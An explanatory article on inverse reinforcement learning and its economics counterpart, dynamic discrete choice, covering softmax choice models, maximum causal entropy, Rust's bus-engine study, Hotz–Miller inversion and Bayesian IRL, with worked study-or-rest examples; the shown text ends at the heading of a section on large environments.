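# Inverse reinforcement learning: estimating what people value in the long run from what they do

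## The problem: from observed choices back to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. An observer starts with a record of choices, such as the routes a driver took or the months in which a mechanic replaced an engine, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, measuring how good that step was in itself for the person who took it. IRL reverses the problem of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program starts with a reward function and learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Economists have a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields began separately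 and arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

The inference is hard because people choose actions partly for their later consequences. A student who spends the evening studying irregular verbs may dislike every minute of it. An observer who took each choice as a sign of enjoyment would conclude that the student enjoys studying verbs, and would not expect the student to stop after the exam. To infer what the student values, the observer needs an explicit account of how later consequences affect present choices.

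### States, actions and rewards

Nearly all work on IRL takes that account from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. At each step the world is in some state s. The person picks an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the world moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.

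Suppose a person is in one of two states, unskilled or skilled, and makes one choice each evening. An unskilled person who studies gets a reward of −1, because studying is tedious, and is skilled from the next evening on. An unskilled person who rests gets 0 and stays unskilled. A skilled person has two ways to use the skill, say playing the piano or the organ, and gets 0.5 for either and stays skilled. Let γ be 0.9, so that a reward tomorrow counts for 0.9 of the same reward tonight, and one ten evenings away for about 0.35.

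A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the person takes action a in state s. For example, "studies on six evenings in ten" describes a policy, but it doesn't explain why the person studies that often.

The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the person can expect from that state onward, with later rewards discounted:

V(s) = the expected sum of r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s

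The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the same sum when the person takes action a first and follows their policy afterwards. It splits into the reward for this step and the discounted value of wherever the step leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′

Suppose for now that the person always takes the best action. A skilled person gets a reward of 0.5 every evening forever, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Studying tonight is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. Resting tonight and studying tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15, and resting forever is worth 0, so the person studies tonight.

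In this example, studying has a lower reward than resting (−1 against 0) but a higher long-term value (3.5 against 3.15). In ordinary speech, "she values studying" could mean either that she likes the hour with the book or that she thinks the hour is worthwhile for what comes after. The −1 describes only the single step. The 3.5 depends on that reward and also on how fast studying works, how long skill lasts, what a skilled person can do with it, and how much the person cares about later evenings. IRL tries to recover the reward, from which an observer can then calculate the long-term value.

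### Where the problem came from

Engineers were the first to study this question. Control theory usually starts from a cost, such as fuel burned or distance off course, and finds the steering rule that minimizes it. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963), working at the RAND Corporation, started from the optimal rule, looked for the criterion that leads to it, and found ways to solve some simple cases. A year later the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer of optimal behaviour could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost, one that grows with the square of each deviation. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the problem's origin to Kalman's question and follow it into the economics of the 1970s, when Thomas Sargent studied a version that unfolded over time,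 using firms' demand for labour.

The first full treatment of a real person's choices concerned Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher either kept each bus's engine or replaced it. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, took ten years of monthly records on 104 of the buses and asked what costs would make Zurcher's decisions optimal. Operations researchers had already written extensively about how to derive replacement schedules from costs, and Rust described the new work as solving the "inverse" problem.

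According to the records, Zurcher replaced the engines of the newer buses about 57,600 miles sooner than those of an older model, although each replacement cost roughly a quarter more. Rust estimated that Zurcher behaved as if monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and by only $1.70 on the older ones, which explains the earlier replacements. These figures appeared in no ledger. They include Zurcher's private sense of how much passenger goodwill a breakdown would lose, which an observer can infer only from his choices.

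Machine learning researchers took up the problem a decade later. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave it its present name in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). In his formulation, the observer must find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, if needed, and a model of the environment, if available. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) reproduce this formulation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*.

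*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, gave the first procedures for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell thought these could help scientists study how animals and people learn, since reinforcement learning might be a good model of that learning and nobody can see an animal's reward function directly. They also thought a machine could learn to do an expert's job by inferring the expert's reward. But they found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem the field has worked on ever since.

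### Why look for a reward when one could copy the behaviour

A simpler way to learn from a demonstrator is imitation learning, in which a program copies what the demonstrator does. The program is trained on pairs of states and actions to predict the action from the state, much as an image classifier is trained to label photographs. This requires no theory of what the demonstrator wants and no assumption that the demonstrator acts well. If the surroundings never change, a good copy will do everything that a program with the demonstrator's reward function could do.

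A copied policy can fail when a person's surroundings change. The policy depends on both what the person wants and what their circumstances allow, and copying it doesn't separate the two. Cao and colleagues connect this problem with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument against the forecasting models of the day. Those models summarised how people had behaved under past government policies. But people's decision rules are their best responses to the government policies they face, so a new policy changes the rules, and the models fail just when a government most wants to use them. An economist needs something that stays the same when the rules change, and a reward function is the natural candidate.

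Rust's bus study is an example of this. Suppose someone wants to know how many engines Zurcher would buy if engines became much more expensive. Prices had hardly changed over the ten years, so a plot of purchases against price would show one small cluster of points, and many demand curves would fit them equally well. Rust used the inferred costs to solve Zurcher's problem again at a range of new prices and got a whole demand curve, most of it at prices Zurcher had never faced.

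Rawat and Rust give a larger example from Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes in the world on new cars. The tax had barely varied, so past data offered little evidence of what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred what Danish households want from cars under the existing tax, then simulated the market under other taxes. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide. The claim about who is better off needs a reward function even more clearly than the claim about revenue does, because a copied policy contains no measure of better or worse.

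Inverse reinforcement learning appeals to machine builders for a slightly different reason, which is that the reward for many tasks is hard to write down. The reward in chess is obvious (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody can write down the equivalent for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving, where a programmer would have to list every relevant behaviour and then decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. It is easier to infer those weights from how people drive. The same explainer quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an inferred reward also remains a useful starting point when the learner's situation differs mildly from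 the demonstrator's, for instance by having some extra states. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers there used recorded trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the routes they then recommended were 16 to 24% better by their measure of quality.

The case for inferring rewards depends on people's wants staying the same when their circumstances change, and on the inferred reward being the right one. A wrong reward that fits the old behaviour can mispredict new behaviour. Inferring a reward is most useful when a change has no precedent, because copying past behaviour can also predict well when circumstances have already varied enough. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that an economist with enough past variation in a tax can predict the effect of changing it without inferring anybody's preferences.

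### From values to noisy choices

To infer values from choices, an observer needs a rule for how values lead to choices. The obvious rule, that people always take the action with the highest Q, does not fit the data. If Zurcher had always acted optimally on mileage alone, he would have made no replacements below a single mileage threshold and always replaced above it. The actual mileages at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300. Because the rule is deterministic, even one observation that doesn't fit it refutes the model.

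The rule also discards information. The perfectly consistent student above studies at the first opportunity, and would do the same if the study reward were −1, −3, +10 or anything else above −4.5, the point at which studying stops being worthwhile. An observer could watch this student for a lifetime and learn almost nothing about how tedious studying is.

Most methods therefore assume that choice is noisy, and noisy in a particular way. Under softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann-rational or logit choice, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

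π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Every action has some chance of being chosen, better actions have more, and an action much worse than the best is very rare. The relative chance of two actions depends on the difference between their Q values. If one action's Q is higher by 1, the person takes it e (about 2.7) times as often. The formula sets the noise scale to 1, which amounts to choosing the unit of reward. The general formula divides Q − V by the noise scale. A large scale makes the choice nearly even, and as the scale shrinks towards zero, the chance that the person takes the best action approaches 1.

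The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and that requirement fixes V:

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summing over the actions available in s

Putting in the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, the mathematician of the RAND memorandum:

V(s) = log Σ exp( r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) )

It is "soft" because the log of a sum of exponentials behaves like a smoothed maximum. This value is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the log of the number of actions. V appears on both sides of the equation, but exactly one V satisfies it, and we can find it by repeated substitution. We start with a guess for V, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat until the values stop changing.

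### The study-or-rest example, solved

Start with the skilled state, because it leads nowhere else. Both actions have the same Q, namely 0.5 + 0.9 V(skilled), so

V(skilled) = log(2 × exp(0.5 + 0.9 V(skilled))) = 0.693 + 0.5 + 0.9 V(skilled)

where 0.693 is log 2. Moving the 0.9 V to the left gives 0.1 × V(skilled) = 1.193, and so V(skilled) = 11.93.

Now the unskilled state. Studying costs 1 tonight and leads to the skilled state tomorrow:

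Q(unskilled, study) = −1 + 0.9 × 11.93 = 9.74

Resting brings nothing tonight and leads back to the unskilled state:

Q(unskilled, rest) = 0 + 0.9 V(unskilled)

So V(unskilled) = log( exp(9.74) + exp(0.9 V(unskilled)) ). Repeated substitution solves this quickly, though algebra can't isolate V(unskilled). A first guess of 0 gives 9.74, substituting 9.74 gives 10.06, and the following rounds give 10.15, 10.17 and 10.18 before the value settles at 10.19. Resting is then worth 0.9 × 10.19 = 9.17, and the chance of studying is exp(9.74 − 10.19) = 0.64.

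| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | Study | −1 | Skilled | 9.74 | 64% |
| Unskilled | Rest | 0 | Unskilled | 9.17 | 36% |
| Skilled | Either of two | 0.5 | Skilled | 11.24 | 50% each |

An unskilled person thus studies on 64% of evenings, although studying is always the less pleasant option. Someone who cared only about tonight (γ = 0) would study on 27%. The difference is the effect of future rewards on behaviour, which IRL has to infer from the observed choices.

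The 64% refers to evenings when the person is still unskilled. Skill never fades in this example, so each person studies exactly once, possibly after some evenings of rest. Cao and colleagues estimate a policy by counting how often the person took each action in each state, which works only if the person keeps returning to every state. Here an observer would have to pool data from many people who all start unskilled and share the same rewards.

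In this example, an observer who knows the reward can also predict how behaviour will change when the environment does, which a copy of the old behaviour cannot do. Suppose the textbook gets worse, and an evening of study now succeeds only one time in four. The copy still predicts a 64% chance of studying. With the reward, the observer can solve the soft Bellman equation again under the new transition probabilities. V(unskilled) falls to 7.23, studying is worth 6.56 against 6.50 for resting, and the predicted chance of studying drops to 51%.

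### What the noise might be

The softmax rule describes the pattern of randomness in a person's choices but not its source, and the source affects what the estimated parameters mean.

Rust explained the apparent randomness by assuming that Zurcher knew things about each bus that the odometer did not record, and chose the best action given what he knew. In the evenings example, the person might have a friend in town, a headache or an unusually interesting chapter to read, none of which the observer can see. Formally, each action carries a hidden extra reward, drawn afresh at every step, and the person picks the action whose Q plus hidden extra is highest. If the extras follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, the softmax formula gives the exact probability that each action is chosen. Daniel McFadden had shown this in 1973 for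 one-off choices, and Rust extended it to choices with later consequences.

This requires assuming that the unobserved influences on each choice are independent from one choice to the next. A headache that lasts a week would violate that assumption. Rust tested it on the buses and found no strong evidence against it for the older bus model, but strong evidence against it for the newer models and for the fleet as a whole. This may be because buses of the same type differed in lasting ways that the records didn't capture.

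Machine-learning researchers derived the same formula from a different assumption. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues compare the two approaches in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*. Economists assume unobserved shocks to each action, while the best-known machine-learning methods maximise entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. In these methods, the person receives a bonus for varied action, equal to the entropy of their policy, on top of the ordinary reward. The bonus is 0 if they always choose the same option and log 2, or about 0.69, if they split evenly between two. A person who maximises reward plus bonus follows the softmax rule exactly, with the same V and Q as in Rust's model.

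Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy, as opposed to what the policy gets them. The best defence they offer comes from Matejka and McKay, who in 2015 derived softmax choice from the effort of finding out which option is best, with entropy measuring that effort. Their derivation covers only a single choice, and extending it to a sequence would mean modelling how the person's beliefs about the options change along the way.

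Hidden factors and a taste for variety predict the same behaviour, so no record of choices in one fixed environment can distinguish them. Both also add the same extra term to the long-term values. The skilled state is worth 11.93, of which only 5 comes from the rewards of 0.5 an evening. The other 6.93 comes from adding log 2 every evening, indefinitely. In Rust's account, this is the gain from having two options and taking whichever suits the evening better, and in the entropy account it is the pleasure of variety. For the unskilled state, 3.31 comes from rewards and 6.87 from the extra term.

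This is why the skilled person in the example has two equivalent actions. With only one action, a skilled person would still earn 0.5 every evening but would have nothing to choose between. V(skilled) would fall to 5, and an unskilled person would study on only 36% of evenings, because becoming skilled would mean giving up a choice. The way the observer divides up the options in a softmax model is therefore an assumption about what people value.

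The remaining possibility is that the person works out the true best values and then sometimes chooses in error. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assumes this. It uses the softmax formula, but with the ordinary values of a person who will act perfectly from tomorrow on. Rust had objected twenty years earlier that this kind of model contradicts itself, because it assumes a perfect planner who departs at random from the plan but never allows for those departures when planning. One can reply that people do seem to plan on the assumption that they will stick to their plans. How far real choices depart from any version of softmax is a question for experiment, but the choice between versions already matters in theory.

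With the example's rewards, the ordinary values are 3.5 for studying and 3.15 for resting, as computed at the start. Softmax choice between them gives a study rate of 59%, while the other accounts give 64%. An observer who sees people study on 64% of evenings, and knows the rewards for resting (0) and using the skill (0.5), can then infer the reward for studying. It is −1 if the noise comes from hidden factors or a taste for variety, but about +1.2 if the noise is error, which would lead the observer to conclude that people enjoy studying. The estimates differ so much because, for someone who will certainly study tomorrow, resting tonight only delays the benefit by one evening. At γ = 0.9, that delay reduces the value of studying by a tenth, so it takes a large change in the reward to produce a small change in how often the person studies.

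## Recovering the reward when the environment is known

Inverse reinforcement learning is easiest when the observer already knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor and lacks only the reward function. Someone studying taxi drivers, for instance, has a map that shows where every turn leads. The observer can test any candidate reward by working out how a person with that reward would behave and comparing that with the recorded behavior. There are too many candidates to test them all, and many fit equally well, so a method needs an efficient way to search and a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

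### Ng and Russell's linear programme

The first method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the person's complete policy, meaning the action they take in every state, and assumes that the policy is optimal. The unknown rewards belong to states rather than to actions. For a fixed policy, the value of each state is a weighted sum of these rewards, because the observer knows how often the person will reach each state and how heavily to discount each visit. The statement "this policy is optimal" then becomes a list of linear inequalities. If a* is the action the person takes in state s, then for every other action a available there,

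Σ p(s′|s,a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′

Any reward function that satisfies the whole list explains the behaviour. Unfortunately, a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, since a person who gains nothing from any state has no reason to prefer one action to another.

Ng and Russell therefore added a heuristic of choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. Ruiz-Serra and Harré write out the resulting problem, in which the observer adds up the gaps between a* and the next-best action in each state, then subtracts a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. The penalty favours explanations that use few rewards. A cap on the size of each reward stops the margin from growing without limit. This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

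The perfectly consistent student always studies when unskilled. Let x be the reward for an evening in the skilled state and y the reward for an evening in the unskilled state. Then V(skilled) = 10x and V(unskilled) = y + 0.9 × 10x = y + 9x, so the gap between studying and resting is x − y. The skilled state adds no gap, since both of its actions lead to the same place. With a cap of 1, the solution is x = 1 and y = −1 if λ is below 1, and x = y = 0 if λ is above 1. The observer learns that the student would rather be skilled than unskilled, but the sizes of the two rewards come entirely from the cap and the penalty.

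Observers rarely know a person's complete policy, so Ng and Russell also gave a version that needs only recorded trajectories, the person's sequences of states and actions. The observer guesses a reward, computes the best policy for it, then looks for a new reward under which the recorded behaviour does better than every policy computed so far. If the recorded behaviour does worse than some policy, the shortfall counts double. Ruiz-Serra and Harré note that the factor of two was arbitrary and that, according to the original paper, changing it made little difference.

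A more serious weakness is the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally. Rawat and Rust relate an objection that Brian Ziebart and colleagues raised in 2010: margin methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed margin, but real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the observer's description of the situation always leaves out something the demonstrator cared about. The linear programme can't explain someone who studies on 64% of evenings unless studying and resting are exactly equal in value.

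### Matching discounted feature counts

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed more modestly to perform as well as the demonstrator, without necessarily finding the demonstrator's reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "is in the right lane" or "has just hit another car", and that the observer knows the features but not the weights.

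Under this assumption, a policy's total expected reward depends only on its discounted feature counts, meaning the expected total of each feature, with later occurrences counting for less. In the example, the features are studying, resting and using the skill. A person who starts unskilled and studies on 64% of unskilled evenings can expect 0.95 discounted evenings of study, 0.53 of rest and 8.52 of using the skill. Multiplying these counts by their weights of −1, 0 and 0.5 and adding the results gives a total expected reward of 3.31.

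Suppose a learner finds a policy with the same three counts. Its total is also 3.31, and it would still equal the demonstrator's total if the true weights were different. The learner therefore does as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, without knowing that standard. An approximate match is almost as good, because if the distance between the two sets of counts is at most ε and the weights have total size at most 1, the totals differ by at most ε.

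Abbeel and Ng search for a match by building a collection of policies. They start with an arbitrary policy and compute its counts. They then find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, compute the optimal policy for those weights, and add it to the collection. They repeat this until no weights give the demonstrator a margin of more than ε. Some random mixture of the collected policies then comes within ε of the demonstrator's counts. To use the mixture, the learner draws one policy at the start and follows it throughout.

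The example shows why this does not recover the weights. Each policy in the collection is optimal for some set of weights, so it can be "study at once" or "never study". A learner who follows the first with probability 94.65% and the second otherwise has the same discounted counts as the demonstrator, who studies on 64% of unskilled evenings. But they behave differently on the second evening, when learners who are still unskilled will never study, whereas 64% of unskilled demonstrators will study that night. The two policies in the mixture are optimal for different sets of weights, and neither set has to resemble the demonstrator's.

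Abbeel and Ng's main test used a simulated car on a motorway, which one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately terrible. The car moved at 56 miles an hour, faster than all the other traffic, and could change lanes or leave the road. After 30 rounds for each style, Abbeel and Ng inspected the candidate policies and picked one, and in every case it reproduced the style. The weights behind these policies mostly made sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee it. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the "nice" driver and +0.23 for the "nasty" one, who tried to hit as many cars as possible. It was only 0.01 for a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, crashing into them as a result. The evidence is qualitative, since nobody had specified a true reward to score the results against.

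In a separate test on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where the true reward was known, the method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than direct copying needed. Abbeel and Ng also proved a bound on how many demonstrations are enough, but it is very conservative. With three features and γ = 0.9, the bound requires about 11,500 trajectories to come within 0.5 of the demonstrator's total with 95% confidence, while the driving test used one per style. *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming* (Bowling and Schapire, 2008) recast the problem as a single linear programme and solved it up to a hundred times faster. This version also returns one stationary policy, in which the chance of each action depends only on the current state, so there is no need to draw a policy at the start.

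### Maximum causal entropy

Many policies can match the same feature counts, so an observer who wants a single answer needs a reason to prefer one. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues supplied a reason based on a principle from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. He proposed choosing the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with the evidence, because it assumes the least beyond that evidence. Here, the observer chooses the matching policy with the highest causal entropy, which is the discounted sum of the entropies of the person's choices. "Causal" means that each choice may depend only on what the person knows when making it.

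In the example, the person who decides again each evening has a causal entropy of 0.97 from choices made while unskilled. The learner who makes a single random draw at the start has 0.21, because everything after the first evening is certain. The principle therefore selects the policy of deciding each evening.

Maximising entropy while matching the counts also yields a reward function. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the derivation, which uses the standard technique for constrained optimisation of attaching a multiplier to each constraint. Solving for the policy gives the softmax rule, with values that satisfy the soft Bellman equation and multipliers that act as the reward weights. Softmax choice, which the previous section assumed about people, follows here from the entropy principle.

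To find the weights, the observer repeats three steps:

1. Backward pass: solve the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, which gives soft values and hence a policy.
2. Forward pass: follow that policy from the starting state and compute its expected discounted feature counts.
3. Update: raise the weight of each feature that the demonstrator accumulates more of than the model does, and lower the others, in proportion to the difference.

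Suppose the observer knows that studying is worth −1 and resting 0, and wants to estimate the reward for using the skill. The demonstrator's count for that feature is 8.52. The calculation below starts from a guess of 0 and adds the full difference each time.

| Round | Reward tried for using the skill | Predicted study rate | Predicted count of skill use | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45.3% | 8.030 | 0.489 |
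| 2 | 0.489 | 63.5% | 8.512 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.496 | 63.8% | 8.516 | 0.003 |

Further rounds bring the estimate to 0.50, the true value. If the observer had to find all three weights, the method would still match the counts but could not determine the weights. The three counts always add up to 10, and the count for using the skill is always nine times the count for studying, so the counts provide only one independent piece of information.

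The same procedure is also a maximum likelihood estimate, meaning that it finds the weights under which the recorded choices were most probable. The softmax rule makes the log-probability of each choice equal to Q − V. When Gleave and Toyer add these terms along a long record, discounting as they go, the value of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. Apart from a constant, this leaves

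log-likelihood = the demonstrator's average discounted reward under the current weights − V(starting state)

If the observer raises a feature's weight, the first term grows at a rate equal to the demonstrator's count for that feature, and V grows at a rate equal to the model's count. The slope of the likelihood is therefore the difference between the counts, which is the update in step 3. The likelihood is highest where the counts match.

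With γ below 1, the "likelihood" in this proof gives later choices less weight than earlier ones, so it is an ordinary likelihood only when γ = 1. The cancellation also requires the recorded transitions to occur in their true proportions, which is roughly the case in a large sample. Unlike the original entropy argument, the likelihood view still applies when the reward is not a weighted sum of features, which allowed researchers to represent the reward with a neural network.

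Gleave and Toyer called the maximum causal entropy method the most popular formulation of IRL. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) builds on the same principle, but averages rewards over the long run instead of discounting them.

### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

The best-known early application used an older form of the method, which maximises the entropy of whole trajectories rather than of the choices within them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. For a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, they trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 drivers. Rawat and Rust report that the 2008 model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a sample not used to fit it.

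Whole-trajectory entropy suits road maps because a driver who chooses a road is certain to end up on it. When outcomes are certain, the two kinds of entropy lead to the same model, in which the probability of a route rises exponentially with its total reward. Two routes with the same total reward are therefore equally likely, however many junctions each has. Rawat and Rust point out that the original form of Bayesian IRL lacks this property and favours paths with fewer branches.

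When outcomes are uncertain, the older form wrongly favours actions with unpredictable results, because it maximises the entropy of the whole trajectory, which includes the randomness of the world as well as that of the person's choices. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a traveller who can take a long, safe path to a goal or a shortcut that might end somewhere bad. In the older model, the traveller can in effect choose the lucky outcome, with a penalty equal to minus the log of its probability. For a student whose bad textbook works one evening in four, that penalty is log 4, or 1.39 units of reward, however bad the consequences of failure. An observer using this model would expect people to gamble far more than they do, and would misread the rewards of anyone cautious. Causal entropy removes the problem by counting only the randomness in the person's own choices.

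### How economists had already solved it

John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines used nearly the same model as the causal entropy paper, 23 years earlier. Rawat and Rust call the two approaches nearly isomorphic because the hidden influences in Rust's model lead to the same equations as entropy does.

Rust's nested fixed point algorithm runs one loop inside another. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for a trial set of parameters, as the backward pass does. The outer loop computes the likelihood of the recorded choices and adjusts the parameters to raise it. The algorithm produces estimated rewards and, from standard statistical theory, a measure of their precision. Its weakness is that the inner loop has to run again for every trial set of parameters, which takes a lot of computation. The number of operations in the usual fast solver grows with the cube of the number of states,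 so doubling the states multiplies the work by about eight.

In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid most of this. Dividing the softmax probabilities of two actions in the same state cancels V, which leaves

log( π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

The observer can estimate the difference between two actions' long-term values directly from how often the person takes each, without solving the person's planning problem. The observed frequencies also describe how the person will behave in every later state, so the observer can compute, once at the start, the discounted feature counts that follow each action. The observer then fits the weights to these counts with a simple one-off choice model.

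This shortcut uses the data less efficiently because it depends on estimated frequencies, which are unreliable for states that people seldom visit, and the errors carry through to the rewards. In 2002 Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed using the first estimate of the rewards to compute better choice probabilities, re-estimating the rewards from those probabilities, and repeating both steps. Rawat and Rust explain that if this process converges, it gives the same answer as the nested fixed point algorithm applied to the choices alone, usually with less computation. They also cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that removes the inner loop and runs up to a thousand times faster.

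### Working the example backwards

We can work through the study-or-rest example by hand with Hotz and Miller's formula. Suppose an observer sees unskilled people study on 63.9% of evenings and rest on the other 36.1%, and sees skilled people divide their time evenly between the piano and the organ. The observer knows that γ is 0.9, that the reward for studying is −1 and that the reward for resting is 0, but doesn't know the reward for using the skill.

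We begin with resting, because it leads straight back to the same state. Its Q is 0 + 0.9 V(unskilled), and the log of its probability is Q − V, which equals −0.1 V(unskilled). Therefore

V(unskilled) = −ln(0.361) / 0.1 = 10.19

Next, we compare studying with resting. The log of the ratio of their probabilities is ln(0.639/0.361) = 0.571, and this must equal the difference between their Q values:

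0.571 = −1 + 0.9 V(skilled) − 0.9 V(unskilled)

V(skilled) = 10.19 + 1.571/0.9 = 11.93

Finally, a skilled person picks each instrument half the time, so ln(0.5) = r + 0.9 V(skilled) − V(skilled), and

r = 0.1 × 11.93 − ln 2 = 0.50

This is the reward we started with in the previous section. The calculation involved no search or repeated substitution. It recovered the reward for using the skill mostly from the behaviour of people who did not have it yet. The even split between piano and organ shows only that the two are equally good. We infer how good they are from how readily unskilled people put up with studying to acquire the skill.

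The observer had to know two rewards in advance because frequencies reveal only differences between Q values. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state. Here both known rewards belong to the unskilled state, which is enough because studying connects that state to the skilled one.

The estimated reward is also sensitive to chance. If the observer watched only 100 people for one evening each, the observed study rate would typically be off by about five percentage points. A rate of 59% would give a reward of about 0.35, and a rate of 69% would give about 0.68.

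### Bayesian IRL

The methods so far return one reward function, even when the data support many others almost as well. Ramachandran and Amir proposed returning a probability for every possible reward function instead. The observer starts with a prior, which is the probability they give each reward function before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood is how probable the recorded choices would be under each reward function. The observer multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, which is the probability they should give each reward function after seeing the behaviour.

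Suppose the observer thinks that the reward for using the skill is 0, 0.5 or 1, each equally likely, and again knows the other two rewards. Under the softmax model, these three candidates imply study rates of 45%, 64% and 77%. If six out of ten unskilled people study on the first evening, the posterior probabilities of the candidates are 30%, 46% and 24%, so the observer has learned very little. If 64 out of 100 people study, the probabilities are about 0.1%, 98% and 2%. In both cases 0.5 is the most probable, so a method that reported only the most probable reward would give the same answer for ten people as for a hundred.

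The prior also makes explicit some choices that are implicit in other methods. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's linear programme corresponds to picking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, a sharply peaked distribution under which most rewards are close to zero. That prior is a poor fit for an observer who thinks people care a little about many things.

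With more than a few unknown rewards, the observer can't list every possibility and has to sample from the posterior. The usual technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves through the possible reward functions and spends more time on the more probable ones. At each step it proposes a change to the current reward, computes the prior and likelihood of the new one, and accepts or rejects it accordingly. The likelihood depends on Q values, and computing these for each proposed reward means solving the whole planning problem, which may happen thousands of times in a run.

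Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the direction of the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes Q values and works out which rewards would produce them:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′), taking the best action a′ in each next state s′

This takes one round of arithmetic, as in the worked inversion above, because once the long-term values are known, the reward is the long-term value minus the discounted value of the future. The maximum appears because Bajgar and colleagues, like Ramachandran and Amir, assume a person who plans perfectly and then chooses with some error. ValueWalk still computes the prior from the reward, with a correction for the change of variables, so it samples from the same posterior as before.

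They compared the computing time per effective sample on three small grids. This measure accounts for the similarity between successive samples.

| States | ValueWalk (seconds) | Original method with a better sampler (seconds) | Original method (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 36 | 0.71 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| 144 | 0.77 | 18.4 | 246 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was about 320 times faster than the original. Part of that gain came from a sampler that uses slopes to make longer, better-aimed jumps. When both methods used the same sampler, ValueWalk was still about 24 times faster because it works in Q values.

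The nine-state grid also shows how a full posterior can reveal more than one explanation for the same behaviour. A traveller started in one corner and headed for another, where it would receive a reward of 10 and the journey would end, while avoiding a square worth −30. After 50 recorded steps, the posterior for most squares centred near the true reward, but for the goal it included both positive and mildly negative values. The traveller might have gone there because the goal was good, or because every other square was bad and reaching the goal ended the journey. In the samples where the goal had a negative reward, the other squares had negative rewards too. A method that returned a single reward function would have reported only one of these explanations.

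Sampling is still slow outside small grids. Bajgar and colleagues also tested ValueWalk on three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. ValueWalk reached expert-level performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, a faster method that approximates the posterior with a distribution of a fixed shape. But training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

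## Recovering the reward in large environments

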